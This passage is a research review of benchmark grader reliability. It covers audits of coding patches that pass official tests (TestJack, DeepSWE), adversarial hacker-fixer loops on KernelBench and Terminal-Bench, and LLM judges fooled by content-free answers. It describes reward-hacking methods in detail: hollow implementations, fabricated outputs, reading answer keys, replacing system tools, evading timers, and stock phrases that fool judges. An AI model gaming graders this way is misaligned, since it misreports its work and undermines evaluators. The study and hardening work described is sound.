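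Wang and colleagues made this check, in the study described earlier, with a tool called PatchDiff. It keeps a test written by a language model only if either the patch or the reference passes it in all 20 runs and the other fails it at least once. This is called differential testing, and it finds differences in behaviour but does not show which ones matter. People had to decide that, and usually they could not. Wang and colleagues estimated that 11.0% of the passing patches were wrong, based on the cases people could decide and on running tests that the benchmark leaves out.

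Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TESTJACK*, try to automate the decision by also using the prompt.

### Three sets of behaviour

TestJack's model of a coding task has three sets, each contained in the next:

behaviours the tests check ⊆ behaviours the prompt requires ⊆ behaviours the reference shows

Suppose a prompt asks for a function that returns a list of words sorted from shortest to longest and leaves the original list unchanged. The only test checks that "pear, fig" becomes "fig, pear". The reference solution also puts words of equal length in alphabetical order, which the prompt does not mention.

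| Behaviour | Tests check it | Prompt requires it | Reference shows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "pear, fig" becomes "fig, pear" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The original list stays unchanged | No | Yes | Yes |
| Words of equal length are in alphabetical order | No | No | Yes |

An audit should flag a patch that rearranges the original list, because it breaks a requirement even though it passes the test. The audit should not flag a patch that keeps words of equal length in their original order, since that patch is correct although it differs from the reference.

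A language model could write new tests from the prompt alone, but it may get an expected result wrong. If it miscounts letters and expects "avocado" before "cherry", every correct patch will fail, and nothing will show that the test is wrong. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes an experiment that filtered patches with generated tests meant to reproduce the reported issues. The filter rejected four-fifths of the patches that the official tests accepted, though wrong expected results may not explain all of those rejections.

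Tests written from the reference alone can instead reject correct solutions, because any behaviour of the reference can become a test. The second patch, for example, is correct but would fail a test for alphabetical order.

TestJack therefore counts a test against a patch only if it meets three conditions:

1. The test checks something the prompt requires.
2. The reference passes it.
3. The patch fails it.

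The first condition excludes the test for alphabetical order, and the second excludes the miscounted one. A test that checks whether the original list is unchanged meets all three conditions for the patch that rearranges that list. A computer can check the second and third conditions by running the test, but a person has to judge the first.

### The audit agent and the reviewer

The audit agent is OpenAI's GPT-5.5, working in the benchmark's own software environment. For each accepted run, it takes these steps:

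1. It builds three copies of the project: one with the patch, one with the reference and one with neither. An official test that passes on the third copy is no evidence that the patch works.
2. It splits the prompt into separate requirements and notes which of them the official tests cover.
3. It looks for code that the official tests never execute, for signs of reward hacking such as hard-coded answers, and for ordinary bugs.
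4. It writes a test for each suspected fault and runs it on the patch and the reference.
5. It reports each fault with the part of the prompt that the patch breaks.

A second language-model agent, the reviewer, then judges whether each test checks something the prompt requires. The reviewer is instructed not to infer requirements from the reference. TestJack refutes a run if the patch fails at least one test that the reviewer considers valid.

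One refuted patch came from a SWE-Bench Pro task on the music server Navidrome. The prompt asked for a new database column to store the paths of each album's images. The only graded test checked that a folder scan found "cover.jpg". GPT-5.6 Sol's patch passed without creating the column, so the server could not store the paths it found. Some of the project's existing tests fail on this patch, but the benchmark does not run them.

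Requirements that the prompt only implies are harder to judge, so Yao and colleagues use the other accepted runs as evidence. If more than half of the models usually fail the test, they treat the prompt as ambiguous and do not refute the runs. One such task was to add alerts to a monitoring program. After two successful checks in a row, all seven accepted patches reported a recovery count of 2, while the reference reset the count to 0 before reporting it. The prompt did not say when to reset the count. By this rule, 29 of the 113 tasks in DeepSWE, the largest source of runs in the study, have ambiguous prompts.

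The rule can also excuse real errors, because models may share a misreading or skip a clear requirement that earns no reward. And it does not protect a run if the audit agent mistakes an implied requirement for a stated one.

### A third of the accepted runs refuted

Yao and colleagues collected 8,862 runs by recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The official tests had accepted 4,487 of them, and TestJack refuted 1,545 of those (34.4%). Counting these as failures lowers the resolution rate, the share of all runs that solve their task, from 50.6% to 33.2%.

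| Benchmark | Accepted runs | Refuted | Share refuted | Resolution rate before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 1,240 | 43.5% | 45.7%, 25.8% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 751 | 219 | 29.2% | 51.4%, 36.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 61 | 7.6% | 80.5%, 74.4% |
| SkillsBench | 55 | 10 | 18.2% | 64.7%, 52.9% |
| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 15 | 53.6% | 35.4%, 16.5% |

DeepSWE supplies 80% of the refutations. On the other four benchmarks together, TestJack refuted 18.6% of the accepted runs.

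Even if every refutation is right, the lower resolution rate is not an estimate of the true success rate, because correct patches that the official tests rejected still count as failures. TestJack re-examines only accepted runs and assumes that the official tests never require more than the prompt does, but OpenAI found that SWE-Bench Pro's tests often do.

Yao and colleagues report no human validation of the refutations. They discuss several cases in detail, but these were chosen and cannot give an error rate. The nearest thing to an outside check is for SWE-bench Verified, where TestJack's 7.6% is not far from the 11.0% that Wang and colleagues estimated partly from human judgements. However, the two studies examined patches from different agents, and neither figure is much evidence about DeepSWE.

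### Sharing tests across runs

Auditing every run separately takes a lot of compute, so TestJack also has a version that uses less. For each task, an agent first writes tests for requirements that the official tests miss, without seeing any patch. TestJack then audits one randomly chosen run that passes these tests, and tries every test confirmed in that audit on all the other runs that passed. It does this for up to three rounds. Runs can share tests because the first two conditions do not depend on the patch.

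One DeepSWE task asked for a new way to store cookies in the Python library HTTPX. Tests written in advance showed that 11 of the 42 accepted runs were faulty. Audits of three of the remaining runs led to four more tests, which showed that another 13 were faulty. One faulty patch lost the marking that restricts a cookie to encrypted connections, so the library could send the cookie over an unencrypted one.

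On the three benchmarks Yao and colleagues tested, the cheaper version refuted 72.4% of the runs that the full audit had refuted, at 15.4% of the cost. But about half of the runs it refuted were ones the full audit had cleared. Judging from the figures for DeepSWE, it refuted 73% of the runs the full audit had refuted and 57% of the runs it had cleared, so the two versions agree only slightly more often than they would by chance.

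If the shared tests are valid, the full audit missed about 920 wrong DeepSWE patches. If many of those tests are too strict, the reviewer is approving invalid tests, and some of the full audit's refutations are probably wrong too. Yao and colleagues mainly blame ambiguous prompts, which suggests that many of the tests are too strict.

Yao and colleagues also compared TestJack with *SWE-ABS* (2026), which strengthens a test suite before any agent has submitted a patch. It writes tests for the code that the reference changes, then generates plausible wrong patches and writes tests to reject them. It refuted 8.5% of the accepted runs and 9.9% of those that the full audit had refuted. They conclude that tests written in advance miss faults specific to one patch. The HTTPX task supports this conclusion, but the comparison uses the full audit as ground truth, so *SWE-ABS* gets no credit for rejecting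 wrong patches that the audit missed.

### Does the reference meet every requirement?

If the reference in the sorting example also rearranged the original list, it would fail the test for that requirement. TestJack would discard the test, and every patch with the same fault would still be accepted. A faulty reference can also make a correct patch look wrong. If the reference contradicts the prompt, a patch that follows the prompt will fail any test based on the reference's behaviour, and only the reviewer can stop that patch from being refuted.

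DeepSWE's reference solutions had a smaller role before TestJack. According to Datacurve's description of the benchmark, *DeepSWE*, grading never uses them, and they exist so reviewers can spot-check the tasks. In *Auditing DeepSWE*, Kim (2026) ran all 113 through their own tests. At first they all failed because Kim's machine lacked a piece of software. After Kim fixed this, four still failed for reasons Kim could not determine. Yao and colleagues audited a version of the benchmark dated one day later and assumed that such failures were largely ruled out.

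Datacurve's *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026) describes a revision that fixed outdated dependencies and removed unreliable tests. Rajan attacked the new version using only tasks whose reference solution passed, and 112 of the 113 tasks qualified.

A reference that passes the official tests may still be wrong on requirements those tests do not cover, and TestJack relies on the reference for those requirements. In the first pass of Rajan's audit of the SWE-smith training data, 169 patches differed from the reference on a case that the issue described, and 15 of them followed the issue more closely than the reference did. A language model had written those issues to fit planted bugs, so references may contradict issues more often there than in DeepSWE. People could check for this in DeepSWE by reading the tests that TestJack discarded because the reference failed them. Some of those tests would be faulty,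 and the rest would reveal faults in the reference.

### The disagreement over DeepSWE

DeepSWE has new tasks and hand-written tests, which Epoch AI describes as checking observable behaviour rather than a specific implementation. Three estimates of how often these tests accept wrong patches differ greatly.

The lowest figure comes from Datacurve, the company that made the benchmark. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that, in a sample of 30 tasks, a language-model judge found that the tests accepted 0.3% of wrong patches and rejected 1.1% of correct ones. TestJack's count implies a false-acceptance rate of about 27% (1,240 of 4,628), if every patch that failed the tests was wrong.

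Rajan examined 1,344 accepted patches from five of the highest-scoring models on version 1.1 and narrowed them down in stages.

| Stage | Patches left | Share of 1,344 |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted by the official tests | 1,344 | 100% |
| Differs from the reference on a stated requirement | 542 | 40.3% |
| Two language models, judging separately, both call it wrong | 47 | 3.5% |
| A stricter model review confirms that it is wrong | 12 | 0.9% |

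The last review found 20 of the 35 patches it did not confirm to be harmless and was inconclusive on the other 15. Rajan calls the 12 a lower bound. No person labelled these cases either.

The new version of the benchmark is unlikely to explain the gap. If it had started rejecting two-fifths of the patches that the old tests accepted, scores would have fallen sharply, but Datacurve found that most scores moved by only a few points.

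The choice of runs may explain some of it. TestJack's sample included weaker models, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro, which may miss more requirements. Rajan also left out tasks whose tests had already been fixed because of the attack audit. These were probably the nine hackable ones, since 103 tasks remained. But even if every accepted patch on those nine tasks was wrong, and they had as many accepted patches per task as the others, including them would raise the share to only about 9%.

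The rule for confirming an error probably matters most. Rajan found differences on stated requirements in 40.3% of the patches, close to TestJack's 43.5%, but then set nearly all of them aside. TestJack refutes a run if it fails even one test that the reviewer judges valid. Rajan's reviewers instead judge whether the patch is a wrong fix, so they can dismiss a difference as harmless.

On long tasks, a rule that fails a patch for missing any single requirement can produce a high failure rate even when the model works carefully. Suppose a task has 30 untested requirements and a model meets each one 98% of the time. If the misses are independent, 45% of its patches will miss at least one requirement (1 − 0.98³⁰).

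The same rule also compounds the reviewer's mistakes. Suppose a correct patch differs from the reference in five ways that the prompt leaves open, the audit agent writes a test for each, and the reviewer wrongly approves a test 10% of the time. TestJack would refute 41% of such patches (1 − 0.9⁵). DeepSWE leaves room for many such differences. According to VentureBeat, its references add 668 lines of code on average, compared with 120 in SWE-Bench Pro, and its prompts are less than half as long as SWE-Bench Pro's.

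Running TestJack's approved tests on Rajan's 1,344 patches would be an easy first step towards explaining the gap. If the tests refuted about 40% of those patches, the choice of models could not be the main cause.

People would have to judge which count is closer to the truth. Programmers could examine random samples of the patches that TestJack refuted, the patches that it cleared, and the 495 differing patches that Rajan's first two reviewers did not both call wrong. They should decide what the prompt requires before seeing how the reference behaves, so that its behaviour doesn't influence their reading. If they confirmed 80 of 100 TestJack refutations on DeepSWE, at least about 35% of DeepSWE's accepted patches would be wrong. If they confirmed only 5, the figure would be about 2%, plus any wrong patches among those that TestJack cleared.

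The programmers would also need the option to answer that the prompt does not settle the question. Wang and colleagues gave that answer for two-thirds of the patches they examined, so a careful study of DeepSWE might produce a wide range of possible rates rather than a single rate.

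## Attacking and repairing graders in a loop: KernelBench and Terminal-Bench

A language model can write a test to block a known exploit, but in Rajan's study the reference solution failed most of the repair tests. Blocking one exploit can also leave others open. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems by alternating attacks and repairs and having a model attempt the task honestly after each repair.

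### How many terminal tasks were hackable

The team first audited 1,968 tasks from five command-line agent benchmarks, including Terminal-Bench. Three models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4) tried to earn the reward without doing the task. They had the task's instructions but not the grader's code.

As in Rajan's audit, some agents told to cheat solved the task properly, so a language-model judge read all 4,848 rewarded runs and classified 75% as hacks. By the judge's classifications, 323 tasks (16%) were hackable. The team manually checked the first 49 tasks with a confirmed hack and found no mistakes.

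Other papers on the same audit report different numbers of hackable tasks. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026), which describes the published dataset of hacks, reports 331 out of 1,860 tasks, the total after removing 108 duplicates from the 1,968. A follow-up from October 2026 reports 409. For Terminal-Bench 2.0 alone, the count rises from 13 of 89 tasks in the first paper to 47 in the follow-up. All three papers report the same 3,632 hacks, so the counts probably differ because of different ways of assigning hacks to tasks.

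Bercovich and colleagues also sorted the hacks into overlapping classes. About 62% were hollow implementations, which pass the tests but contain no real logic. About 29% fabricated the expected output, 15% read the grader's code or an answer key, and 12% replaced system tools. Many tasks had several unrelated weaknesses, so fixing one would not have been enough.

### The hacker–fixer loop

The loop uses three language-model agents: a hacker, a fixer and a solver. The solver first gets up to four attempts at the original task, and the team drops the task if all four fail. Each round then has three steps:

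1. The hacker tries to earn the reward without doing the task. It has three attempts and can learn from its failures. If all three fail, the loop ends and the task counts as "robust against the current hacker".
2. The fixer studies the successful attack and edits the grader or the software environment to block it. It cannot change the task's instructions. If it decides that the hacker solved the task legitimately, it changes nothing.
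3. The solver attempts the task honestly. If the new grader accepts its work, the repair stays. Otherwise the system undoes the repair and shows the fixer what went wrong.

The loop runs for up to ten rounds. The third step tests for false rejections: the solver supplies an alternative valid completion that the repaired grader has to accept. Without this step, the fixer could stop every attack by making the grader reject everything.

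Zhong and colleagues wanted to use a weak model to protect graders against stronger attackers, an approach they call weak-to-strong hardening. They used Gemini 3 Flash as both hacker and fixer, and gave it two advantages. The hacker could read the grader's code, which the attackers in the final evaluation could not. Fixers working on different tasks could share repairs through a common pool.

### KernelBench and the reference solution that hid a strict error

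Each KernelBench task is to write a kernel, a program for graphics processors, that runs faster than a reference written with the PyTorch library. The grader compares the outputs of the two programs and then times both. All 100 tasks in the benchmark's first level use the same grader, so Zhong and colleagues evaluated the repaired version on one of those tasks.

Gemini 3.1 Pro turned 15 exploit strategies collected from public reports into 133 attacks. It also made 49 attacks without hints and 49 honest attempts. An attack succeeded if the grader reported a speedup of at least 12 times, and an honest kernel passed if it was correct and ran at least half as fast as the reference. Claude Opus 4.7 was a second attacker and honest solver.

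| Share that succeeded | Original grader | After the loop | After a final correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known exploits, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62% | 0% | 0% |
| Unaided attacks, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0% | 0% |
| Honest attempts, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | 0% | 98% |
| Known exploits, Opus 4.7 | 44% | 0% | 0% |
| Unaided attacks, Opus 4.7 | 61% | 0% | 0% |
| Honest attempts, Opus 4.7 | 90% | 0% | 92% |

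The grader that came out of the loop stopped every attack, but it also rejected every honest attempt. A defence against code that inspects the running grader had also disabled the standard PyTorch function for loading a custom kernel, which the task's instructions show as the normal way to submit one. To save time, the team had used the reference solution in place of a language-model solver. The reference never calls that function, so it still passed and the loop kept the repair.

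One fixer noticed the problem in round 11. It wrote a small test solution that used the blocked function, saw it fail, and narrowed the defence. The grader then accepted 94% of Gemini's honest attempts but only 22% of Opus's, because a second defence was breaking kernels that managed their own connection to NVIDIA's matrix library, a style Opus preferred. In the next two rounds, the fixer copied the broader defence back from the pool, and acceptance returned to zero.

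After the loop ended, the team showed the fixer one legitimate kernel that the grader had rejected and asked for the smallest change that would let the kernel pass. The fixer relaxed both defences, and the attacks still failed.

Zhong and colleagues argue that a language-model solver would have caught the blocked function in every round. That is likely, since the instructions recommend using that function. But a solver that wrote kernels in Gemini's style would usually have passed the round-11 grader, even though that grader rejected most of Opus's work. Strictness probes therefore need solutions that use different methods, preferably from different models.

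The correction also shows that a grader can look secure because it is too strict. When the team applied the same relaxation to the round 5 grader, Gemini's success rate rose from 5% to 41% with known exploits and from 0% to 61% without hints. Much of the round 5 grader's protection had come from rejecting custom kernels of every kind.

### Terminal-Bench and its separate graders

On Terminal-Bench, the loop ran on 77 tasks with a real solver, again Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini 3.1 Pro then attacked each task once with each of eight known exploits and three times without hints. It also made three honest attempts at each task.

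| Share of attempts that earned the reward | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Known exploits | 50% | 39% |
| Unaided attacks | 39% | 17% |
| Honest attempts | 76% | 65% |

These are averages over attempts, but a policy needs only one working exploit. After hardening, at least one of the eight known exploits still succeeded on 92% of the tasks. At least one of the three unaided attacks succeeded on 30%, down from 56%.

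KernelBench was easier to harden than Terminal-Bench because the hackers on every task attacked the same grader code, so a repair found on one task protected all the others. Fixers on 45 tasks added 171 changes to the shared pool. The final grader for the evaluated task included changes from 13 other tasks and none from its own fixer. On Terminal-Bench, each task has its own tests, and only some of the surrounding scripts are shared.

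The pool itself may have mattered less than having only one grader to repair. On KernelBench, letting the hacker read the grader's code reduced the success rate of known exploits to 2% and of unaided attacks to 0%, without any sharing. On Terminal-Bench, sharing repairs without giving the hacker that access raised the success rate of known exploits from 43% to 51%, once a judge had removed honest solutions from the count. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the fixers never saw this class of attack and that the code they added gave attackers more to exploit.

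Terminal-Bench also ran its tests in the same container (an isolated copy of the system) where the agent had worked. All eight known exploits tampered with programs that the grader relied on, and better tests are a weak defence against that. Other tasks cannot be fixed by changing the grader. One requires an agent to erase a file by overwriting it several times, but inside the container the result looks the same as an ordinary deletion.

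On Terminal-Bench, the honest pass rate fell by 11 percentage points, although the paper's conclusion describes solver performance as preserved. In one task about debugging a logistic regression, the fixer added a test that compared gradients with a reference. The test blocked agents that faked a successful fit, but it also rejected honest solutions that added regularization, a common technique for preventing overfitting.

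Testing each repair with a single honest attempt is unlikely to catch small losses of this kind. If each of ten repairs rejected 1.5% of the remaining valid solutions, a valid solution would pass any one repair 98.5% of the time, but the final grader would accept only 86% of the original number (0.985¹⁰), which is about the drop observed.

### The October follow-up

*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) changed the loop in response to both problems. Before any attack, the system moves the grader into a fresh container and copies over only the agent's output files that are on a list. The agent can no longer tamper with the grader's tools directly, and the fixer can shorten the list if an attack gets through one of the files.

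Each repair now has to pass three checks. A language-model reviewer blocks changes that weaken the tests or alter what counts as finishing the task. The system then replays a collection of earlier legitimate solutions, all of which must pass. Finally, a solver attempts the task without seeing the reference or the grader. If it succeeds, the system adds its solution to the collection where possible.

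The team hardened 102 Terminal-Bench tasks with GPT-5.6 Luna, over at most 15 rounds, and tested them with three stronger models. The results for Claude Opus 5, the most successful attacker, were:

| Share of attempts that succeeded | Original | Grader moved | After the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided attacks | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Known exploits | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| Attacks by a model that reads the grader's code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |
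| Honest attempts | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |

Moving the grader accounted for most of the improvement against known exploits and unaided attacks. The loop accounted for nearly all the improvement against an attacker who could read the code. These rates are not directly comparable with those from the first study, because the team chose tasks that Luna could both solve and hack, used a different attacker, and counted an attack only if a judge confirmed it.

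Attacking each repaired version was useful because it exposes weaknesses that a repair introduced or that an easier exploit had hidden. In a comparison run, the team instead collected up to 15 successful attacks on each task and then made one repair, using the same three checks. After that repair, Opus 5 still succeeded in 83.3% of its attacks when it could read the code.

Removing all the checks on repairs sharply lowered Opus 5's honest pass rate, to 71.2%, but lowered its success rate when reading the code only from 63.1% to 57.5%. The honest pass rate was 87.6% without just the replay step and 91.5% without just the fresh solver, so the other checks seem to have caught most of what that solver would have.

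The fresh solver did catch one overly strict repair that replay had missed. In a task to build an image classifier, the repair shortened the list of files that the grader received. All 11 stored solutions still passed, but the fresh solver's program depended on a file no longer on the list. The system rejected the repair, and the fixer restored the file while keeping its new checks against cheating.

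On 53 KernelBench tasks, the success rate of Opus 5's unaided attacks fell from 93.1% to 0%, and its honest pass rate barely changed. When it could read the code, however, 81.1% of its attacks still succeeded. On 155 tasks from SETA, a large collection of automatically generated terminal tasks, the success rate of unaided attacks fell from 90.1% to 35.1%. Honest pass rates dropped more on SETA, by 5 points for Opus 5 and 8 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

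The method is cheap enough to use on large collections of training tasks. Zeng and colleagues estimate that hardening costs $1.45 per Terminal-Bench task and $4.42 per KernelBench task, excluding some model calls.

### What "robust against the current hacker" means

In the first version of the loop, a task usually counted as robust once one model had failed to hack it three times in a row. This is weak evidence of robustness even against that model. A hacker that succeeds in 20% of independent attempts would still fail three times in a row about half the time (0.8³ = 51%). The follow-up also requires that the loop has made at least one repair and that no earlier attempt on the current version has earned the reward.

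A stronger attacker may find exploits that the hacker missed. In one KernelBench task from the follow-up, the hacker first tampered with the reference results, then returned worthless output during the timed runs, and then reused a stored result. The fixer blocked each exploit in turn. After five repairs, the hacker failed three times and the task counted as robust, but Opus 5 then found a way to do the real computation where the timer did not measure it. Zeng and colleagues therefore describe robustness as "an empirical stopping outcome rather than a security guarantee".

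Zhong and colleagues expect the gap to be smaller when the hacker and the policy come from the same generation of models, since they should find similar exploits. But a policy in training makes far more attempts than the hacker. Three tries will almost certainly miss an exploit that turns up once in 1,000 attempts, while 100,000 completions would include about 100 examples of it for training to reinforce.

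The KernelBench evaluation in the first study did not test this kind of learning, because the team generated the attacks once and scored the same kernels against every version of the grader. This is reasonable for an attacker that gets no feedback, but a policy in training gets feedback with every reward. Neither study trained a policy on the hardened tasks, so the effect of the hardening on reward hacking during training is still unknown.

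Benchmark developers have begun to use such attacks before release. The official Terminal-Bench project adopted an earlier version of the loop to audit its tasks. In *Multi-step SWE*, Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) attacked early versions of their own graders. One grader reported a 194-fold speedup for a program that reused stored results, compared with 38-fold for the reference solution. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) set aside benchmarks with fatal design flaws, then repeatedly attacked and repaired four others, reducing the share of hackable tasks from nearly 100% to under 10%.

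Some developers also keep checking their graders during training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes using language-model judges to check the policy's successful patches for signs that they had exploited gaps in the tests (false acceptance), and to look for hidden tests that required unsupported assumptions (false rejection).

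## Language-model judges and rubrics

Many tasks have neither a test suite nor an answer that simple rules can match. For these tasks, developers often use a language model as the grader, usually in one of two ways.

A reference judge receives a question, a reference answer and a completion, and decides whether the completion matches the reference. The completion gets a reward of 1 for a "yes" and 0 for a "no".

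A rubric judge scores the completion against a list of weighted criteria written for that prompt. A medical rubric might add points for advising a visit to a doctor and deduct them for inventing a dosage. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, combine the judge's verdicts as follows:

reward = (weight of desirable criteria met + weight of undesirable criteria avoided) ÷ total weight

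If a rubric has three desirable criteria worth 5, 3 and 2 points, a completion that meets only the first and last earns 0.7. Both kinds of judge can give wrong verdicts. A rubric can reward the wrong things even when the judge applies every criterion correctly.

### Probes for judges

Near-misses and alternative valid completions can also test language-model judges. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) creates near-misses by rewriting a response so that it breaks the rubric, and alternative valid completions by reformatting or paraphrasing the response.

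Judges also need to be tested on answers with no content, because many judges accept them. This test would be pointless for most rule-based checkers, since nearly any set of rules rejects such answers.

### Content-free answers

Zhao, Liu and colleagues discovered this weakness when a training run collapsed (*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2025). The policy's completions shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or parts of words). They contained stock phrases that introduce a solution but no solution, and the judge kept rewarding them. According to Gupta and Joshi, 94% of the outputs became the same phrase.

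Zhao and colleagues then tested judges with ten content-free answers, including punctuation marks, a blank space and opening phrases in several languages. They used each one as the whole answer to questions from five collections. The table gives the average false-acceptance rate and the highest rate for any one answer on any one collection. The last column shows the judges' agreement with people on 500 ordinary answers, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

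| Judge | Average | Highest | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | Not given |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | Not given |

Qwen2.5-72B, the judge in the collapsed run, agreed closely with people on ordinary answers but accepted two-thirds of the content-free ones. These models are now old, and newer judges may do better.

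The rates also varied between question collections. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted 0.7% of the content-free answers on a general-knowledge collection and 28.2% on competition maths, while o1 accepted 0.4% on competition maths and 17.6% on school arithmetic. A tester who used only one collection could easily have missed either judge's high rate of false acceptance.

Asking the judge to reason first and taking the majority of five verdicts lowered the average to 50.9% for Qwen2.5-72B but raised it to 40.4% for Qwen2.5-7B. Removing the question from the judge's prompt worked better on maths, cutting Qwen2.5-72B's rate on the MATH collection from 78.7% to 2.8%. Perhaps a judge that sees the question tends to check whether the reference answers it and to neglect the completion. The rate on general reasoning questions fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, and a judge often needs to see those questions to make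 sense of the answers.

### Probes drawn from a judge's own output

Zhao and colleagues chose their ten answers by hand. *AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) automates the search by looking through short texts that the judge model is likely to write. A policy could plausibly produce such text during training, unlike the garbled strings used in many attacks on language models.

They tested six general-purpose judges on four collections of questions. In 22 of the 24 combinations, at least one of the discovered strings fooled the judge on more than 90% of the questions. This rate is for a whole pool of strings, which contained 936 for Llama 3.3 70B on MATH. The median rate for a single string was 30.3%. Zhao and colleagues' ten answers, also counted as a pool, averaged between 54% and 72% on three collections and 96.5% on the fourth, but a pool of hundreds has many more chances to succeed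 than a pool of ten.

A policy is also more likely to write a wrong solution than none. When Li and colleagues added the strings to the end of wrong solutions, the average false-acceptance rate was 58.1% for Omni-Judge, a model trained to judge maths answers, and 27.5% for Llama 3.2 3B. It was at most 23% for the Qwen and Gemma judges.

Some apparently successful attacks contained correct answers, so the verdicts accepting them were correct. A search of Omni-Judge's own output found 526 strings that it accepted, but 491 of them contained the reference answer. In Rajan's audit of coding tasks, some "attacks" also turned out to be the real fix.

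The two studies disagree about Omni-Judge. Zhao and colleagues found that it accepted one content-free answer on 49.4% of MATH questions, while Li and colleagues report that all ten content-free answers together fooled it on 0.01%. The teams presumably used different prompts or read the verdict differently. Identifying the grader therefore requires the judge's prompt as well as its name, just as it requires the settings for Math-Verify.

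### A judge that rejects too much

Some judges mostly err by rejecting right answers. Gupta and Joshi cite *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025), which reports that AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for maths, rejected 39.2% of right answers and accepted only 2.0% of wrong ones. By contrast, in another study Gupta and Joshi cite, a language-model judge on MATH-500 rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

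If a policy gets 5% of its attempts right, about 38% of AceMath's rewards would go to wrong work, compared with about 88% for the other judge. AceMath's rewards would be more reliable on such hard questions, even though it would reject two in five of the policy's correct solutions. However, the wrong answers in its test were artificially corrupted, so its 2.0% false-acceptance rate may not hold for the mistakes a policy makes.

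If a developer knows a judge's false-acceptance and false-rejection rates, the training algorithm can compensate for them. El Mansouri and colleagues estimated these rates for existing reward models and corrected the training signal, which raised accuracy by up to 6.7 points on maths and 1.5 on code. Their method assumes that, for a given question, the judge is equally likely to accept any wrong completion. That assumption fails when a judge accepts content-free answers far more often than other wrong answers.

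### Why a more accurate judge can train a worse policy

Large differences in judge accuracy affect how well the trained policy performs, but smaller differences predict it poorly. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which training with judges that were at most 81% accurate made a policy worse, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it.

Huang and colleagues showed this using the setup described earlier, in which a small model rechecks answers that a rule-based maths checker has rejected. Fine-tuning the small model to judge answers improved its verdicts on a fixed test set, but did not improve the policy trained with it.

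| Second checker | Precision | Recall | Policy's best average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 55.0 |
| Small model, not fine-tuned | 0.68 | 0.49 | 57.3 |
| Same model, fine-tuned | 0.73 | 0.62 | 55.6 |

After about 450 training steps, the reward from the fine-tuned judge rose sharply, while GPT-4o, the team's independent check, approved fewer and fewer completions. The policy had begun to write single symbols and long stretches of meaningless text, and its benchmark scores then collapsed.

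A fixed test set can hide a weakness in a judge because it reflects the answers that models gave before they were trained with that judge. Suppose one in 1,000 wrong answers in the test set has no content, and the judge accepts all of these. They add only 0.1 percentage points to its false-acceptance rate. During training, however, rewarding these answers makes them more likely, and they can eventually make up most of the output.

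Direct probes do not fully predict collapse either. Huang and colleagues tested 13 classes of empty or manipulative answer on 471 questions. Fine-tuning raised the small model's acceptance of answers with a manipulative opening from 21.7% to 35.0%, but lowered its acceptance of gibberish from 20.8% to 10.6%. Yet gibberish was one of the exploits the policy found when trained against the fine-tuned model, while training against the original model did not collapse. Huang and colleagues suggest that their policies were too weak to exploit the original model, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because the same starting policy exploited the fine-tuned one.

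Chance probably affects whether a training run produces many false acceptances. Li and colleagues trained a very small policy on MATH ten times with Qwen3-30B as the judge, changing only the random seed. Five of the runs collapsed, which they defined as at least 200 false acceptances among 8,000 completions. Across their maths runs with this judge, 88% of the false acceptances were empty completions.

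They also trained with a judge called general-verifier, which had wrongly accepted their discovered strings on fewer than 4% of questions in every collection. All five runs collapsed. When a solution broke off before reaching an answer, the judge generated an answer itself and then approved the solution. The probes had replaced the whole answer with a short string, so they did not test unfinished solutions.

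Policies can take a while to exploit a judge's biases. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) planted eight biases in rubric judges. According to Gupta and Joshi, policies exploited six of them, after between 68 and 478 steps, so a short trial run could miss most of these exploits.

Huang and colleagues had better results with xVerify, a model trained to give a verdict without writing out its reasoning. Its larger version accepted at most 1.1% of answers in the six main classes of probe, and its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training. Huang and colleagues suggest that an answer has more opportunity to influence a judge that writes out its reasoning. But the judges that Li and colleagues fooled also gave their verdicts immediately, so training a judge to classify answers probably matters too.

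### Fine-tuning judges on discovered failures

Zhao and colleagues' results support that explanation. An earlier team had fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 160,000 labelled answers, without targeting any exploit, and the resulting judge accepted 1.1% of the content-free answers instead of 12.6%. Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 opening sentences from longer solutions, labelled as wrong, which reduced the rate to 0.1%. Agreement with people stayed about the same, at 0.90 compared with 0.91. Zhao and colleagues did not train a policy against the improved judge.

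Li and colleagues fine-tuned judges on the strings they had discovered, and for Omni-Judge the choice of strings was critical. They sorted the strings into nine classes by form and tested Omni-Judge on strings found with other model families. Before fine-tuning, at least one of these unseen strings worked for 30.4% of questions.

| Strings used for fine-tuning | Questions on which an unseen string worked | Right answers accepted |
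|---|---|---|
| 5, each from a different class | 1.3% | 83.5% |
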